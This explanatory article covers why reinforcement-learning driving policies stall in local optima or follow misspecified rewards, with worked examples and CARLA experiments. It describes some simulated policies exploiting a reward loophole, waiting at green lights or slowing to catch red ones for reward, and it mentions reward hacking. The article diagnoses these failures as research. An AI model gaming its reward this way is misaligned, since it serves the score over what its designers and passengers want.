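# Why reward-maximising driving policies settle in local optima that people reject, and how the gap is detected

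## What a driving policy learns from its reward, and two ways it can disappoint

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program improves at a task by trial and error, guided by a numerical score. Researchers use it to train software that drives cars, mostly in simulators, where crashes do no harm. The trained software can earn a high score and still drive in a way nobody wants, for example by staying parked, waiting at green lights or failing to merge. Such behaviour has two different explanations, which can look the same from outside the car. Nearly all the evidence comes from simulators and recorded drives, so conclusions about cars on public roads need some caution.

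### One car on one route

A car might have to drive from a parking bay to an office three kilometres away, past a few junctions and one set of traffic lights. Its software acts in short time steps, perhaps ten a second. At each step the world is in some *state*, which includes the car's position and speed, the positions of everybody else, and the colour of the light. The software usually has only some of this information. It receives an *observation*, which OpenAI's introductory *Key Concepts in RL* defines as a partial description of the state. It then outputs an *action*, such as an amount of steering, throttle and brake.

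A *policy* is the rule, usually a neural network, that turns what the car observes into an action. It outputs a probability for each action, so in a given situation it might brake nine times out of ten and accelerate once. A *trajectory* is one drive recorded as a sequence of states and actions. A trajectory produced by running a policy, usually in a simulator, is also called a *rollout*.

After every step a formula, the *reward function*, gives the learner a number. The car might earn a point for each metre of progress along the route and lose a few hundred for a collision. The sum of these rewards over the trajectory is the *return*. Knox, Allievi and colleagues (2021), in *Reward (Mis)design for Autonomous Driving*, write it as

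$$G(\tau) = \sum_t R(s_t, a_t, s_{t+1}),$$

where $\tau$ is the trajectory, $R$ the reward function, and $s$ and $a$ the states and actions. The score of a policy $\pi$ is then its expected return, $J(\pi) = E[G(\tau)]$, an average over the many drives it could produce as traffic and its own random choices vary. Whatever $R$ leaves out has no effect on the score. If no term covers passenger comfort, a violent lurch costs nothing.

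In practice, most learners maximise a slightly different sum, in which a reward $t$ steps ahead is multiplied by $\gamma^t$, where the *discount factor* $\gamma$ is a little below 1. The default is 0.99 in OpenAI's *Proximal Policy Optimization*, a page of documentation for a widely used training algorithm. At ten steps a second, a reward ten seconds away then counts for about 37% of its full value, and a reward a minute away for about 0.24%. At departure, reaching the office several minutes later adds almost nothing to the sum. Knox and colleagues point out that the undiscounted sum is generally considered correct for a task with a natural end, such as a trip, but that nearly all the driving papers they examined use discounting anyway, because it helps deep networks learn.

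### Training by small improvements

The network's behaviour depends on a large set of numerical parameters, $\theta$. Training runs the current policy for a batch of drives, works out which actions led to more return than expected, and shifts the parameters a little so that those actions become likelier and the disappointing ones rarer. Then it collects new drives with the new policy and does the same again, thousands of times over. Methods of this kind go by the name *policy gradient*. Schulman, Wolski and colleagues (2017), in *Proximal Policy Optimization Algorithms*, give the usual estimate of the direction of the shift:

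$$\hat g = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \hat A_i\, \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(a_i \mid s_i).$$

The sum runs over the $N$ steps in the batch. The *advantage* $\hat A_i$ estimates how much better an action is than the policy's average in that state. The gradient after it is the direction in parameter space that makes the action more probable. Multiplying the two shifts the policy towards better-than-average actions, with larger shifts for larger advantages.

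Proximal policy optimisation (PPO), the algorithm from that 2017 paper, is now the usual choice for driving. *A Comprehensive Review of Reinforcement Learning for Autonomous Driving* (Delavari, Khanzada and Kwon, 2025) covers about 100 papers that use CARLA, an open-source driving simulator. More than 80% of those papers relied on model-free methods, which learn from experience without first building a model of how the world responds, and the review describes PPO as the dominant one. PPO performs several updates on each batch and *clips* them, so that once a good action has become more than, say, 20% likelier than before, making it likelier still does not improve the objective. On seven simulated robot tasks, scored so that a random policy gets 0 and the best result gets 1, Schulman and colleagues got an average of 0.82 with clipping at 20% and −0.39 without clipping.

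The drawback is that the policy has to reach good driving through small changes, each of which looks like an improvement judged by the drives it currently produces. Sometimes no such path exists. Suppose the car has learned to sit behind a slow lorry. A slightly bolder version mostly produces half-finished overtakes, which score worse than following, while a policy that overtakes cleanly would score better than either. The lorry-following policy is then a *local optimum*, meaning that no small change improves it under the given reward, although a very different policy scores higher. The policy with the highest expected return is the *global optimum*.

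Theory gives only limited assurance that training will find the best policy. *On the Theory of Policy Gradient Methods* (2019) describes a "folklore guarantee" that training converges to a stationary point, where the slope of the objective is zero, if the objective is smooth enough and the gradient estimates are exact or unbiased. That point could be the global optimum, a local optimum or a plateau with higher reward beyond it. In *Global Optimality Guarantees For Policy Gradient Methods*, Bhandari and Russo (2019) identified conditions that rule out bad stationary points, and several classic control problems meet them. Driving through city traffic with a neural network is very different from those problems, so the conditions may not hold.

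PPO's method of exploring makes this worse. It tries new actions only by sampling from the policy's own probabilities, and OpenAI notes that these typically become less random during training because the updates favour rewards the policy has already found. A car that rarely overtakes therefore collects little evidence about overtaking.

Engineers call a policy *converged* when it has stopped changing, whether or not a better policy exists. If they infer convergence from a flat curve of return, the policy may in fact still be changing. Beukman, Khetarpal and colleagues (2026), in *Preventing Learning Stagnation in PPO*, trained PPO to move simulated robots with 512 different body shapes. With badly chosen settings, the success rate went flat while the policy kept changing a great deal from one update to the next, moving around a local optimum without settling. When they reloaded a saved copy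 and held each new policy closer to its predecessors, learning resumed immediately. PPO is also used to train driving policies, but these were robots in a simple physics simulator, so the result does not show how often driving policies get stuck this way.

### Stall and misspecification

A driving policy can finish training with a return that looks respectable and still drive in a way people dislike. The *preference gap* is the difference between how the car drives and how people want it to drive.

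One possible cause is a *stall*, where learning has stopped or nearly stopped at a policy even though another policy has a higher $J$. Stalls include local optima and long plateaus on which progress is too slow to matter. The other possible cause is *misspecification*, where the policy that maximises the reward is not what people want. A better learning algorithm can fix a stall, but with a misspecified reward it produces the unwanted driving more reliably.

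A policy may keep the car parked because its reward is faulty or because learning gets stuck in a local optimum. *DriveMind* (2025) compares its own reward with fourteen earlier designs, one of which only penalises collisions. PPO trained on that reward converges to near-zero speed. The fault lies in the reward, because a car that never moves never drives into anything, and zero penalties is the highest possible return. Knox and colleagues describe the other cause. When the reward favours completing the trip but penalises collisions heavily, a policy that still drives badly may correctly learn that, at its present level of skill, staying still gives a higher return than driving. It can then get stuck in what they call a "conservative local optimum of not moving", even though a competent driver would get a much higher return under the same reward.

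The two cars would look the same on video. To tell the cases apart, one has to search for a policy that scores better under the same reward. For the car that Knox and colleagues describe, finding a policy that reliably completes the trip and calculating its average return would settle the question. It is much harder to show that no better policy exists, because a search that finds nothing may have been a poor one. Either conclusion requires the policies' returns, but Knox and colleagues complain that driving studies often report other measures instead, which obscures how much of the bad driving comes from imperfect optimisation and how much from the reward.

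Both faults can be present at once. A car could be stuck in its parking bay under a reward that weights speed so heavily that the best policy would tailgate. Fixing the stall would then give people a car that tailgates. Under a bad reward, a policy that stopped learning early may even drive more acceptably than the optimum. The preference gap therefore shouldn't be treated as the sum of one part due to the stall and another due to the reward.

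*Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling* (Leike, Krueger and colleagues, 2018), which deals with reward functions learned from human feedback, defines the *reward-result gap* as the difference between the reward a policy is given and the reward it seems to pursue. Finding the second would require perfect inverse reinforcement learning, a flawless way of inferring the reward from behaviour. The car stuck in its bay has such a gap because its designers reward it for arriving, but it behaves as if it were rewarded for standing still. The car with nothing but a collision penalty has no gap, however much people dislike the result.

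Their many reasons include rewards that are too sparse (most steps bring none), poorly shaped, or of the wrong order of magnitude. Bad training settings may stop learning too early, or the learner may explore too little or behave in unintended ways while it is still learning. The world may also change after training, or an adversary may craft inputs that disrupt the policy. These last two are not stalls in the sense used here, so the reward-result gap is a broader concept than a stall. The gap is also more useful as a concept than as a measurement, because many reward functions would make standing still the best policy, and behaviour alone does not determine which of them to use for comparison.

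Leike and colleagues add that designers might have to tailor the reward to the learner's particular weaknesses, not just make it express what people want. This is a sensible way to end a stall, but it can also introduce a misspecification, because the tailored reward may have a different best policy from the original.

### What people want, and why it is hard to score

People can express preferences about drives in several ways. The simplest is a *preference comparison*, a judgement that one of two trajectories is better. Knox and colleagues observe that people find it difficult to score drives consistently but sometimes find it easy to say which of two is better. A reward function agrees with a comparison if it gives the better drive the higher return, but the comparison doesn't show how much better that drive is. People can also give *ratings*, which put a number on a drive, but these need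 to be used with care. Leike and colleagues report that people who train a program by giving it rewards directly generally do so poorly, and that their rewards depend on the policy they are watching. For example, a clumsy left turn might earn praise early in training and a complaint later.

*Demonstrations* don't use numbers. A person drives, and the program takes the drive as an example. This requires someone who can do the task nearly as well as possible, and it records how people drive, which may not be how they would like to be driven. Finally, there are *stated rules*, from traffic law to a company's own policy. *A Review of Reward Functions for Reinforcement Learning* (Abouelazm, Michel and Zöllner, 2024) recommends a rulebook, which is a set of rules ranked by priority. A rulebook could let a car cross a solid line to avoid hitting a cyclist.

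These forms can disagree, even within one person. Somebody may drive at 55 in a 50 zone every morning, believe that automated cars should obey the limit, and pick the faster of two clips when asked which drive was better. A preference gap is therefore always relative to particular people and a particular way of asking them. Leike and colleagues leave the question of whose preferences should count outside the scope of their paper, despite its "obvious importance".

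Even if people agree on all that, somebody has to write the reward as a formula. A formula that only stands in for what people want is called a *proxy reward*. In experiments, researchers often write a second formula, called the *true reward*. Although it is also a formula that somebody wrote, they treat it as what people want and use it to judge the policy.

Driving resists this treatment. Knox and colleagues list progress, time on the road, collisions, obedience to the law, fuel, wear on the vehicle, the passenger's experience and the effects on everyone outside the car. A designer has to quantify each of these and then combine them into one number. Abouelazm and colleagues sort the terms found in published work into safety, progress, comfort and traffic rules, commonly added up with weights:

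$$r = w_{\text{safety}}\, r_{\text{safety}} + w_{\text{progress}}\, r_{\text{progress}} + w_{\text{comfort}}\, r_{\text{comfort}} + w_{\text{rules}}\, r_{\text{rules}}.$$

The terms in the reward conflict. Every trip adds risk, so penalising risk discourages the car from setting off, and penalising hard braking discourages emergency stops. Designers have little to guide their choice of weights, and the right weights may change with the manoeuvre or the setting. Individual terms also cause problems. For example, the industry standard for comfort that Abouelazm and colleagues discuss evaluates the vibration reaching a passenger's spine. This depends on the passenger's age and height, so the standard is of little use for a driverless taxi whose passengers change often.

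Passengers, taxi firms, manufacturers, regulators, cyclists and local residents also all have a stake in how a car drives. Knox and colleagues expect the weight of each group's interests to differ between vehicles and between regions with different driving cultures, so a single ideal reward function for all cars may not exist.

Much of a trip's value also becomes known only at the end, when the car has or hasn't arrived. After a half-hour drive, it is hard to tell which of about eighteen thousand actions deserve the credit. Designers therefore use *reward shaping*, which adds reward for behaviour they think leads to good outcomes, such as keeping to the centre of the lane. Shaping makes learning easier, but it can change which policy earns the most reward.

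Knox and colleagues found no research on how to measure how well a finished reward function fits the interests of the people affected. They report that people tend to train a policy on the reward, watch the policy drive, and ask what in the reward might explain the behaviour they dislike. A designer who does this with a stalled policy will look for a fault in a reward that may not have one.

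## How learning stops short: a worked example of a car that waits

An invented example, small enough to solve on paper, shows how learning can stall. A car at a junction decides once whether to go or wait. Its reward is 2 for waiting, 10 for getting across and −20 for crashing. These numbers keep the arithmetic easy, but nobody would accept a real car that crashed as often as this one. In the example, people want the car to learn to cross well and then to cross.

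The car goes with probability $p$. Its skill $s$ runs from 0 for a beginner to 1 for the best driver it can become, and its probability of crashing when it goes is

$$q = 0.5 - 0.45s.$$

A beginner therefore crashes half the time, and a fully skilled car crashes one time in twenty. Going earns $10(1-q) - 20q = 10 - 30q$ on average, which gives an expected return of

$$J = p(10 - 30q) + 2(1-p) = 2 + p(13.5s - 7).$$

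The best policy is to become skilled and always go, which earns 8.5. But a beginner who goes loses 5 on average, so waiting is the better choice at that stage.

Training follows the slope of $J$ in each direction:

$$\frac{\partial J}{\partial p} = 13.5s - 7, \qquad \frac{\partial J}{\partial s} = 13.5p.$$

The slope for $p$ is negative until skill reaches about 0.52, so training first makes the car go less often. (If the penalty for a crash were 100, this threshold would be about 0.95, although skilled driving would still beat waiting.) The slope for skill is always positive, but it shrinks as $p$ falls, because a car that rarely goes gets little practice. The outcome depends on whether skill passes the threshold before $p$ gets close to zero.

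### Learning speed decides the outcome

Suppose the policy is a *softmax*, the usual way for a network to turn scores into probabilities. With two actions, this comes down to a single score $\theta$, with $p = 1/(1+e^{-\theta})$. The score starts at 0, so $p$ starts at 0.5, and skill starts at 0. Let the learning rate for skill be $k$ times the learning rate for the score. With exact slopes and small steps, the two change at the rates

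$$\frac{d\theta}{dt} = p(1-p)(13.5s - 7), \qquad \frac{ds}{dt} = 13.5\,k\,p.$$

Dividing one by the other and integrating from the starting point gives the path that the car follows through training:

$$\theta + e^{\theta} = 1 + \frac{6.75s^2 - 7s}{13.5\,k}.$$

The right-hand side is lowest at $s \approx 0.52$, where going becomes better than waiting. With equal learning rates ($k=1$), $p$ has fallen only from 0.5 to 0.48 by then. Skill keeps rising, $p$ recovers, and the car learns to drive. If skill learns 100 times more slowly ($k=0.01$), $p$ falls to about four in a million before it starts to rise. With steps of 0.01, the car with equal rates needs about 220 updates before it goes nine times out of ten, while the other car needs about 47 million, even though both have the same reward, starting point and best policy.

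The policy could plausibly learn to go less often much faster than it learns to cross well, because the first takes a change to only one preference and the second takes many coordinated changes in steering, timing and braking.

The figure of 47 million also assumes exact slopes. A real learner estimates them from the drives in each batch, and in practice this car never recovers. At four in a million, it goes about once in 250,000 decisions, so a batch of a thousand decisions will almost always contain nothing but waiting. Every decision then earns 2, no action looks better than average, and the update is zero. When the car does go, the attempt may well end in a crash and push $p$ down further.

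Strictly speaking, the car is on a very long plateau, not at a local optimum. A softmax never gives an action a probability of exactly zero, so a little more skill always improves the return very slightly. If the policy could set $p$ to exactly zero, waiting with a skill below 0.52 would be a true local optimum, because going slightly more often would lower the return and extra skill would make no difference to a car that never goes.

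An engineer could not see this distinction in the training curve. Once $p$ falls to one in a hundred thousand, the expected return is within about 0.00002 of 2. A single crash in 100,000 test decisions would shift the measured average by about ten times that much.

### The same waiting under a different reward

If the reward for waiting rises from 2 to 9, the expected return becomes $9 + p(13.5s - 14)$, and the bracketed term is negative even at full skill. The car still waits, but waiting is now the global optimum under its reward, because skilled driving earns only 8.5.

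*Q-Learning Lab* (Jueng, 2026) produced the same pair of opposites in a teaching program. A simple learner moves around a grid of 25 squares. The goal is eight steps from the start and gives a reward of 10, each earlier step gives −0.1, and the discount factor is 0.95. Two pits also end the run, the nearest four steps from the start. Falling into a pit gives −10 by default, but students can change that number.

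When the pit paid 5, the learner headed for a pit in all ten repetitions of the experiment. This was a mistake under the reward as written. The discounted return is

$$0.95^3 \times 5 - 0.1\,(1 + 0.95 + 0.95^2) \approx 4.00$$

for the pit and 6.38 for the goal. Because the pit is close and ends the run, the learner rarely got far enough to find out what the goal was worth. When the pit paid 20, the learner again chose it in all ten repetitions, and this time it was right to, because the pit was now worth 16.86. The best policy switches from the goal to the pit at a pit reward of 7.774.

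| Set-up | What the learner does | What that earns | What the alternative earns | Cause |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waiting pays 2 | Waits | 2 | 8.5 (skilled driving) | Stall |
| Waiting pays 9 | Waits | 9 | 8.5 (skilled driving) | Reward |
| Pit pays 5 | Enters the pit | 4.00 | 6.38 (goal) | Stall |
| Pit pays 20 | Enters the pit | 16.86 | 6.38 (goal) | Reward |

Jueng admits to first misreading the +5 result as *reward hacking*, in which a learner earns a high score in a way its designer did not intend. Jueng's mistake was corrected using *value iteration*, which calculates the best policy exactly by working through every state. This calculation is quick for 25 squares but infeasible for city traffic, so nobody can fill in the table's fourth column with certainty for a driving policy.

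### When good actions become too rare to learn from

The waiting car's trouble is a general feature of policy-gradient training. For a softmax policy with a separate score for each action in each state, *On the Theory of Policy Gradient Methods* gives the slope for one such score as

$$\frac{\partial J}{\partial \theta_{s,a}} = \frac{1}{1-\gamma}\; d(s)\; \pi(a \mid s)\; A(s,a).$$

Here $d(s)$ is the discounted share of time the policy spends in state $s$, $\pi(a \mid s)$ is the probability that it takes action $a$ there, and $A(s,a)$ is that action's advantage. Because these factors multiply, even an excellent action barely changes the policy if the car rarely reaches the state or rarely tries the action there.

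The same paper gives a severe example, a chain of states where only one of four actions leads towards a reward at the far end. If the policy picks that action less than a quarter of the time in every state, the slope is at most $(1/3)^{H/4}$ for a sufficiently long chain of about $H$ steps. A minute of driving at ten decisions a second is 600 steps, for which the bound is below $10^{-71}$. The slope is almost flat even though the policy is far from the best. A tiny slope can therefore mean either that the policy is nearly as good as possible or that it never visits the states where it could do better. Algorithms built to explore systematically solve the chain without an exponential number of trials, so the difficulty comes from following the slope.

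Even so, the paper proves that softmax policy gradient does reach the global optimum eventually. Mei, Xiao and colleagues (2020), in *On the Global Convergence Rates of Softmax Policy Gradient Methods*, added a speed. For a single decision with fixed rewards between 0 and 1, the shortfall from the best expected reward after $t$ updates is at most

$$\frac{1}{c^2 t},$$

where $c$ is the lowest probability that the best action ever has during training. If $c$ were four in a million, as for the waiting car at its worst, $1/c^2$ would be around 60 billion, and the bound would say nothing useful until training had run for longer than that.

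Small differences at the start can decide how low $c$ falls. Mei and colleagues consider three actions worth 1.0, 0.9 and 0.1. A policy that starts with probabilities of 5%, 1% and 94% converges quickly. But if the first two probabilities are swapped, the policy chooses the second-best action five times as often as the best one. The second-best action therefore gets larger updates at first, and its probability grows faster than the best action's.

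Learning can be much slower than this on longer problems. *Global Convergence of Policy Gradient Methods in Reinforcement Learning, Games and Control* (2023) describes a result that, for any discount factor above 0.96, there are problems with many states on which softmax policy gradient takes exponential time or longer to get even moderately close to the best policy. The slowdown again occurs when the best action has a probability close to zero. Mathematicians constructed these problems as worst cases, and learning may be faster in ordinary driving.

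The guarantee of eventual success also rests on assumptions that driving breaks:

- **A separate score for each action in each state.** A driving network has far too many possible states for that and shares its parameters among them, so a change meant for a roundabout can alter how the car behaves at traffic lights.
- **Exact slopes.** A driving policy learns from a finite batch of noisy drives.
- **Starts in every state.** The proof needs some chance of beginning a run anywhere. A car that always sets off from its parking bay never starts halfway through a merge at 90 km/h, and whether training still reaches the optimum without such starts was left by the paper as an open question.

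A simulator can at least help with the last of these, since engineers can start drives in the middle of a merge or an overtake.

Another common remedy is *entropy regularisation*, a bonus for keeping the choice of action random. Mei and colleagues proved that it makes convergence much faster, again assuming a table of scores and exact slopes. It would also keep the waiting car's probability of going from falling so low. But the bonus slightly changes the objective, so that the best policy keeps some randomness, and at a junction the car could go when it ought to wait.

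### A helpful reward that leads to a dead end

Designers often try to overcome the lack of feedback by rewarding progress towards the destination. Trott, Zheng and colleagues (2019) studied a simple version in *Keeping Your Distance*. The learner gets a reward of 1 if it ends close enough to the goal, and otherwise a penalty equal to its remaining distance. Reaching the goal is still the best outcome, so the global optimum is unchanged. But the distance penalty can create new local optima wherever the learner would have to move away from the goal to reach it. A car whose destination lies across a river, with the nearest bridge a kilometre back, could end up parked on the bank.

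They tested this in a maze with PPO. With the distance reward, PPO consistently went into a corridor at the top of the maze and did not reach the goal in any of five runs. Their remedy, *Sibling Rivalry*, has the same policy make two attempts from the same start towards the same goal. The reward steers each attempt away from the other's end point, which pushes later attempts out of the dead end. The method also leaves the attempt that ended closer to the goal out of the update, unless it reached the goal or the two ended near each other. With this change, PPO found the goal in all five runs.

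The maze was simple, and a road planner would normally use distance along the route, which removes the river problem. But traffic creates similar traps that a route planner doesn't account for. To overtake a parked lorry, a car may have to slow down, wait and leave its lane, all of which can lose reward before the car makes any progress. The result also shows that a shaped reward can cause a stall without being misspecified, so tracing bad driving to the shaping does not show that the reward's best policy is bad.

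### Skills that get in each other's way

A driving policy has to learn many skills in one network. Schaul, Borsa and colleagues (2019), in *Ray Interference*, showed how this alone can produce plateaus, using a problem with two situations and two possible actions. Each situation has its own correct action, and the learner's performance in them is $J_1$ and $J_2$, the probability of choosing correctly. One parameter affects both situations, in opposite directions. As training follows the combined slope, performance in situation 1 changes at the rate

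$$\dot J_1 = g_1\,(2g_1 - g_2), \qquad \text{where } g_i = J_i(1-J_i),$$

and the rate for $J_2$ has the same form with the two swapped.

Suppose situation 1 is merging, which the car gets right 10% of the time, and situation 2 is following a lane, which it gets right 40% of the time. The formula gives a rate of change of about −0.005 for merging and +0.094 for lane-following, so the car gets worse at merging as it gets better at following lanes. Once it follows lanes almost perfectly, lane-following stops dominating the updates, but by then the car merges so rarely that its own drives contain few merges to learn from. The overall return rises, goes flat and starts rising again much later.

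Schaul and colleagues found that the plateaus disappeared when they removed either condition, by giving each situation its own network or by using data from random actions instead of the learner's own policy. With eight situations, each plateau took exponentially longer to overcome than the one before. The researchers used tiny artificial problems, and they stress that plateaus are not present everywhere in deep reinforcement learning, perhaps because common engineering practices happen to prevent them.

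Their advice on detection carries over easily to driving. Engineers can plot success at merging, turning and lane-following separately and look for one skill that isn't improving while the others are. They should also look at individual training runs, because averaging many runs hides plateaus. If a plateau shortens when the network is larger or when training uses a fixed set of drives, interference probably caused it.

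### Scoring a good human drive

An engineer with a finished policy usually has no formula for the best possible return. A person who drives better than the policy can serve as a substitute. Ng (2022), in *Machine Learning Yearning*, calls this the *optimisation verification test* and explains it with a helicopter that learns to land with its engine off. Its landings are worse than a human pilot's, and the engineer wants to know whether to blame the learning algorithm or the reward. The test is to compute the same reward for both trajectories and compare:

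- If $R(\tau_{\text{human}}) > R(\tau_{\text{policy}})$, the reward correctly ranks the human's landing higher, and the learner failed to find something as good. The engineer should work on the learning algorithm.
- If $R(\tau_{\text{human}}) \le R(\tau_{\text{policy}})$, the reward gives the worse landing at least as high a score. The engineer should work on the reward.

The human only has to do better than the policy, not drive optimally. To apply this test to driving, an engineer has someone drive the same routes in the same simulator, then scores the recordings with the reward function that trained the policy. This requires no retraining. Ng also suggests repeating such a test for every error and counting the results. If the reward is at fault in 95% of the junctions a policy handles badly, a better learning algorithm can fix at most about 5% of them.

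To tell whether the learner or the reward is at fault, the engineer should compare the car's average return with a skilled person's over many drives, including the bad ones. Suppose waiting earns the car 9, while the person goes. A safe crossing earns 10, so after one such drive the engineer would blame the learner. But the person crashes one time in twenty and averages 8.5, which is less than 9, so the fault is in the reward. Ng's *Advice for applying Machine Learning*, a set of Stanford lecture slides, makes this comparison between the human's control policy and the learned one. The slides put a check of the simulator first. If the helicopter in their example flies well in simulation but badly in the air, the engineer should suspect the simulator before the algorithm or the reward.

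Discounting can also change which outcome scores higher. If the pit in Jueng's gridworld gave a reward of 8, it would score 6.57 to the goal's 6.38 with discounting, but 7.7 to the goal's 9.3 without it. Similarly, a human drive that takes several minutes to reach its destination may have the higher total reward but score lower once rewards are discounted. The engineer should score both drives with the learner's discount, and then perhaps without it, to see whether the discount is the problem.

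If a human driver scores higher than the policy, better driving is possible under the same reward, but the reward may still be wrong. A careful human would outscore a parked car even if the reward favoured tailgating. The human may also have seen things that the car's sensors miss, in which case no amount of training would let the policy match the human's driving. The comparison is safer if the person gets only the information that the network receives.

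When the human's drive earns less reward than the policy's, the reward has ranked at least one pair of drives wrongly. This is strong evidence against the reward, provided people agree on which drive was better. Learning may have stalled too, since this result doesn't show that the policy has reached the reward's optimum.

### Restarts, more training and a better starting point

Where no suitable human drive exists, or its result is unclear, engineers can search for a better policy directly. The easiest way is to train again from different random starting parameters. If one run earns a much higher return, the others had stalled. Agreement between runs is much weaker evidence that no better policy exists, because restarts that share an algorithm and a reward tend to settle in the same local optimum. All ten of Jueng's learners chose the pit when it gave a reward of 5, and all five of Trott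 and colleagues' PPO runs missed the goal when trained on the distance reward, although a better policy existed in both experiments.

Longer training can reveal that a flat curve is only a plateau, but the engineer can't tell from the curve how long to wait. According to Ng's slides, it is often very hard to tell from the objective whether an algorithm has converged. The slow waiting car would look fully trained for tens of millions of updates.

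Starting from a better policy is more informative. An engineer can first train the network to imitate human drives and then continue with reinforcement learning under the original reward. In the junction example, when the reward for waiting is 2, a car that starts with a skill of 0.6 goes more and more often and ends up with a return of 8.5. When the reward for waiting is 9, even a car that starts fully skilled and almost always goes will drift back to waiting, and its return will rise. Noisy updates can also spoil a good policy, so if the car goes back to its old behaviour while its return falls, the learning algorithm is at fault. If the return rises, the reward favours the behaviour that people dislike.

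## Simulated cars that would not drive or waited at green lights

Jaeger, Dauner and colleagues (2025) wanted to train driving policies in the CARLA simulator on far more data than earlier studies had used. *CaRL* reports that some of their simulated cars hardly moved, and others stopped at traffic lights and stayed there when the light turned green. The cars that hardly moved appeared when the researchers changed a training setting but not the reward, which suggests that learning had stalled. The cars that waited at green lights are harder to classify.

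The reward came from Roach, a driving policy that Zhang, Liniger and colleagues trained with PPO in *End-to-End Urban Driving by Imitating a Reinforcement Learning Coach* (2021). Roach receives the positions of nearby road users directly from the simulator as a top-down image, so camera errors can't explain its mistakes.

### A reward built from targets

At every step, Roach's reward compares the car with a target speed, position and direction:

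$$r = \left(1 - \frac{|v - v^*|}{6}\right) - 0.5\,d - \phi - 0.1\,c + r_{\text{end}}.$$

- The speed term, in brackets, is 1 when the car's speed $v$ equals the target $v^*$, and falls as the two move apart. The highest target is 6 m/s, about 22 km/h.
- The position term subtracts half a point for each metre $d$ between the car and the centre line of its route.
- The orientation term subtracts the angle $\phi$, in radians, between the car's heading and the direction of the route.
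- A small steering term subtracts 0.1 whenever the steering changes noticeably from one step to the next ($c=1$).
- The last term applies only when a drive ends early. It is $-1-v$ for a collision or for running a red light or stop sign, and −1 for leaving the route or standing still for more than 90 seconds.

Hand-written rules set the targets. A detector checks for vehicles, pedestrians, red lights and stop signs ahead. If it finds none, the target speed is 6 m/s. Otherwise, the target speed falls linearly to zero as the obstacle gets closer. A route planner chooses the lane and where the car must change lanes. The drive ends if the car strays more than 3.5 metres from the planned line.

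This gives the learner feedback at every step, and Zhang and colleagues report that the speed term helped training substantially. They acknowledge that errors in the detector carry over into the driving. Roach brakes on motorways for vehicles in neighbouring lanes because the detector treats them as obstacles. It also tends to collide after right turns, where the detector's 40-degree field misses people and vehicles on the right. The braking comes from a misspecified reward, since even a perfect learner could collect the full speed reward only by slowing down for those vehicles in neighbouring lanes.

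### Larger batches, parked cars

PPO divides each batch of driving steps into *mini-batches* and makes one update for each. Large mini-batches are attractive because many simulators can fill them in parallel. Jaeger and colleagues collected four times as many steps per round, which raised the mini-batch size from 256 to 1,024. They did this with both the Roach reward and their own simpler reward for progress along the route.

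The policies drove 36 test routes, each one to two kilometres long, with staged dangers such as another car running a red light. Performance was measured by CARLA's *driving score*, the percentage of the route completed multiplied by a factor that shrinks with every infraction. For each setting, five policies were trained from different random seeds, and each was evaluated three times. The figures after ± are standard deviations across the five policies.

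| Reward | Mini-batches of 256 | Mini-batches of 1,024 |
|---|---|---|
| Roach reward | 34 ± 7 | 2 ± 2 |
| Route-completion reward | 21 ± 11 | 38 ± 3 |

With the Roach reward and large mini-batches, the car did not drive at all on many routes. A car standing in the middle of its lane and pointing the right way gets no penalty for position or orientation. On an open road its speed term is 0, so its total reward per step is also 0.

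A car early in training gets less than that by driving. Suppose it drives at 3 m/s on an open road, one metre off the centre line and 0.3 radians (17 degrees) off course, while correcting its steering. The speed term gives 0.5, but the other three take away 0.5, 0.3 and 0.1, which leaves −0.4 per step. A collision at that speed takes away another 4. Standing still brings a penalty of 1, but only after 90 seconds, and discounting makes that penalty worth only about 0.01% as much when viewed from the start. The Roach car therefore has the same trade-off as the invented car at the junction.

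With mini-batches of 256, cars trained on the same Roach reward completed 86% of their routes on average, so better policies under that reward almost certainly existed. The driving score is not the return under that reward, but the difference in scores is so large that the parked cars are unlikely to have had the higher return.

Jaeger and colleagues hypothesise that larger mini-batches make training more prone to local optima because they smooth the gradient. A gradient estimate from 256 steps is noisier than one from 1,024, and the noise might occasionally push a policy out of a poor region. The experiment does not isolate this effect. If all runs used ten million steps, as the published settings indicate, those with mini-batches of 1,024 made about 39,000 updates and those with mini-batches of 256 made about 156,000. By the end of training, the parked policy had begun to accelerate but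 had not learned to steer. It may have been on a plateau, where more updates would eventually have taught it to drive.

Fewer updates can't be the whole explanation, because the simpler reward did better with the same reduction. The reward and the training setting seem to have caused the failure together. However, the driving score alone may not reveal the cause. In another test, they kept Roach's original settings but used a learning rate 25 times higher, and the score also fell to 2, from 22. They attribute that drop to policy changes that were too large for the data PPO was reusing.

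Zhang and colleagues had anticipated that cars might stand still, so their original training method included a hint. When a drive ended because the car was blocked, an extra term pushed the actions of its last hundred steps towards accelerating. Jaeger and colleagues based their mini-batch experiment on settings that they list as having no such hints. Restoring the hint, or training the parked policy for longer, would show how firmly it was stuck.

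### Waiting for the next red

At a red light the target speed is zero, so a stationary car collects the full speed reward of 1 at every step. When the light turns green, the target rises to 6 m/s, and a car that stays still gets no speed reward until the next red. CARLA's lights often stay red for a long time and green for a short time. Jaeger and colleagues show a policy that, after about two million training steps, waited at a green light, and they attribute this to the reward it would collect once the light turned red again.

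Suppose a light is green for 10 seconds and red for 30. Counting from the start of the green, a car that never leaves gets a discounted return of about 35. A perfect driver gets close to 1 at every step, whether moving or stopped, for a return just under 100. But a beginner who averages 0.3 per step and crashes after ten seconds gets about 18. On these numbers, waiting is the better choice for the beginner, though it is far from the best policy under the reward.

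In many training runs, the policy eventually learned to drive through green lights. Even so, one fully trained policy slowed from 4 to 3 m/s as it approached a green light, then sped up to 5 m/s once past it. Jaeger and colleagues presume it slowed to improve its chance of catching the next red.

The arithmetic makes this plausible. At 4 m/s on an open road the speed term is 0.67, while a car stopped at a red light gets 1. Slowing to 3 m/s for two seconds loses about 3 points of discounted return, and stopping at a 30-second red light gains about 32. Slowing therefore increases the expected return if it raises the chance of a red light by at least about ten percentage points. A car that could safely hold 6 m/s would gain nothing by slowing, since it would already get the maximum.

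The late behaviour can therefore be both a stall and a loophole. The reward function gives credit for time spent at red lights, which passengers don't want, but this credit only benefits a policy that drives imperfectly. If no policy can drive perfectly in CARLA's traffic, even the best achievable one might seek out some red lights, which would mean the reward is misspecified as well.

Ordinary caution could also explain the slowing, because a light may change as the car arrives and running a red light ends the drive. To test this, an engineer could retrain the policy with no speed reward for standing at red lights. If the car still slowed at green lights, caution would be the more likely cause. Without retraining, the engineer could check the second network that PPO trains, which predicts future return. If its prediction rose whenever a light turned red, red lights increased the policy's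 expected return, although this alone wouldn't prove that the car slowed down to catch them.

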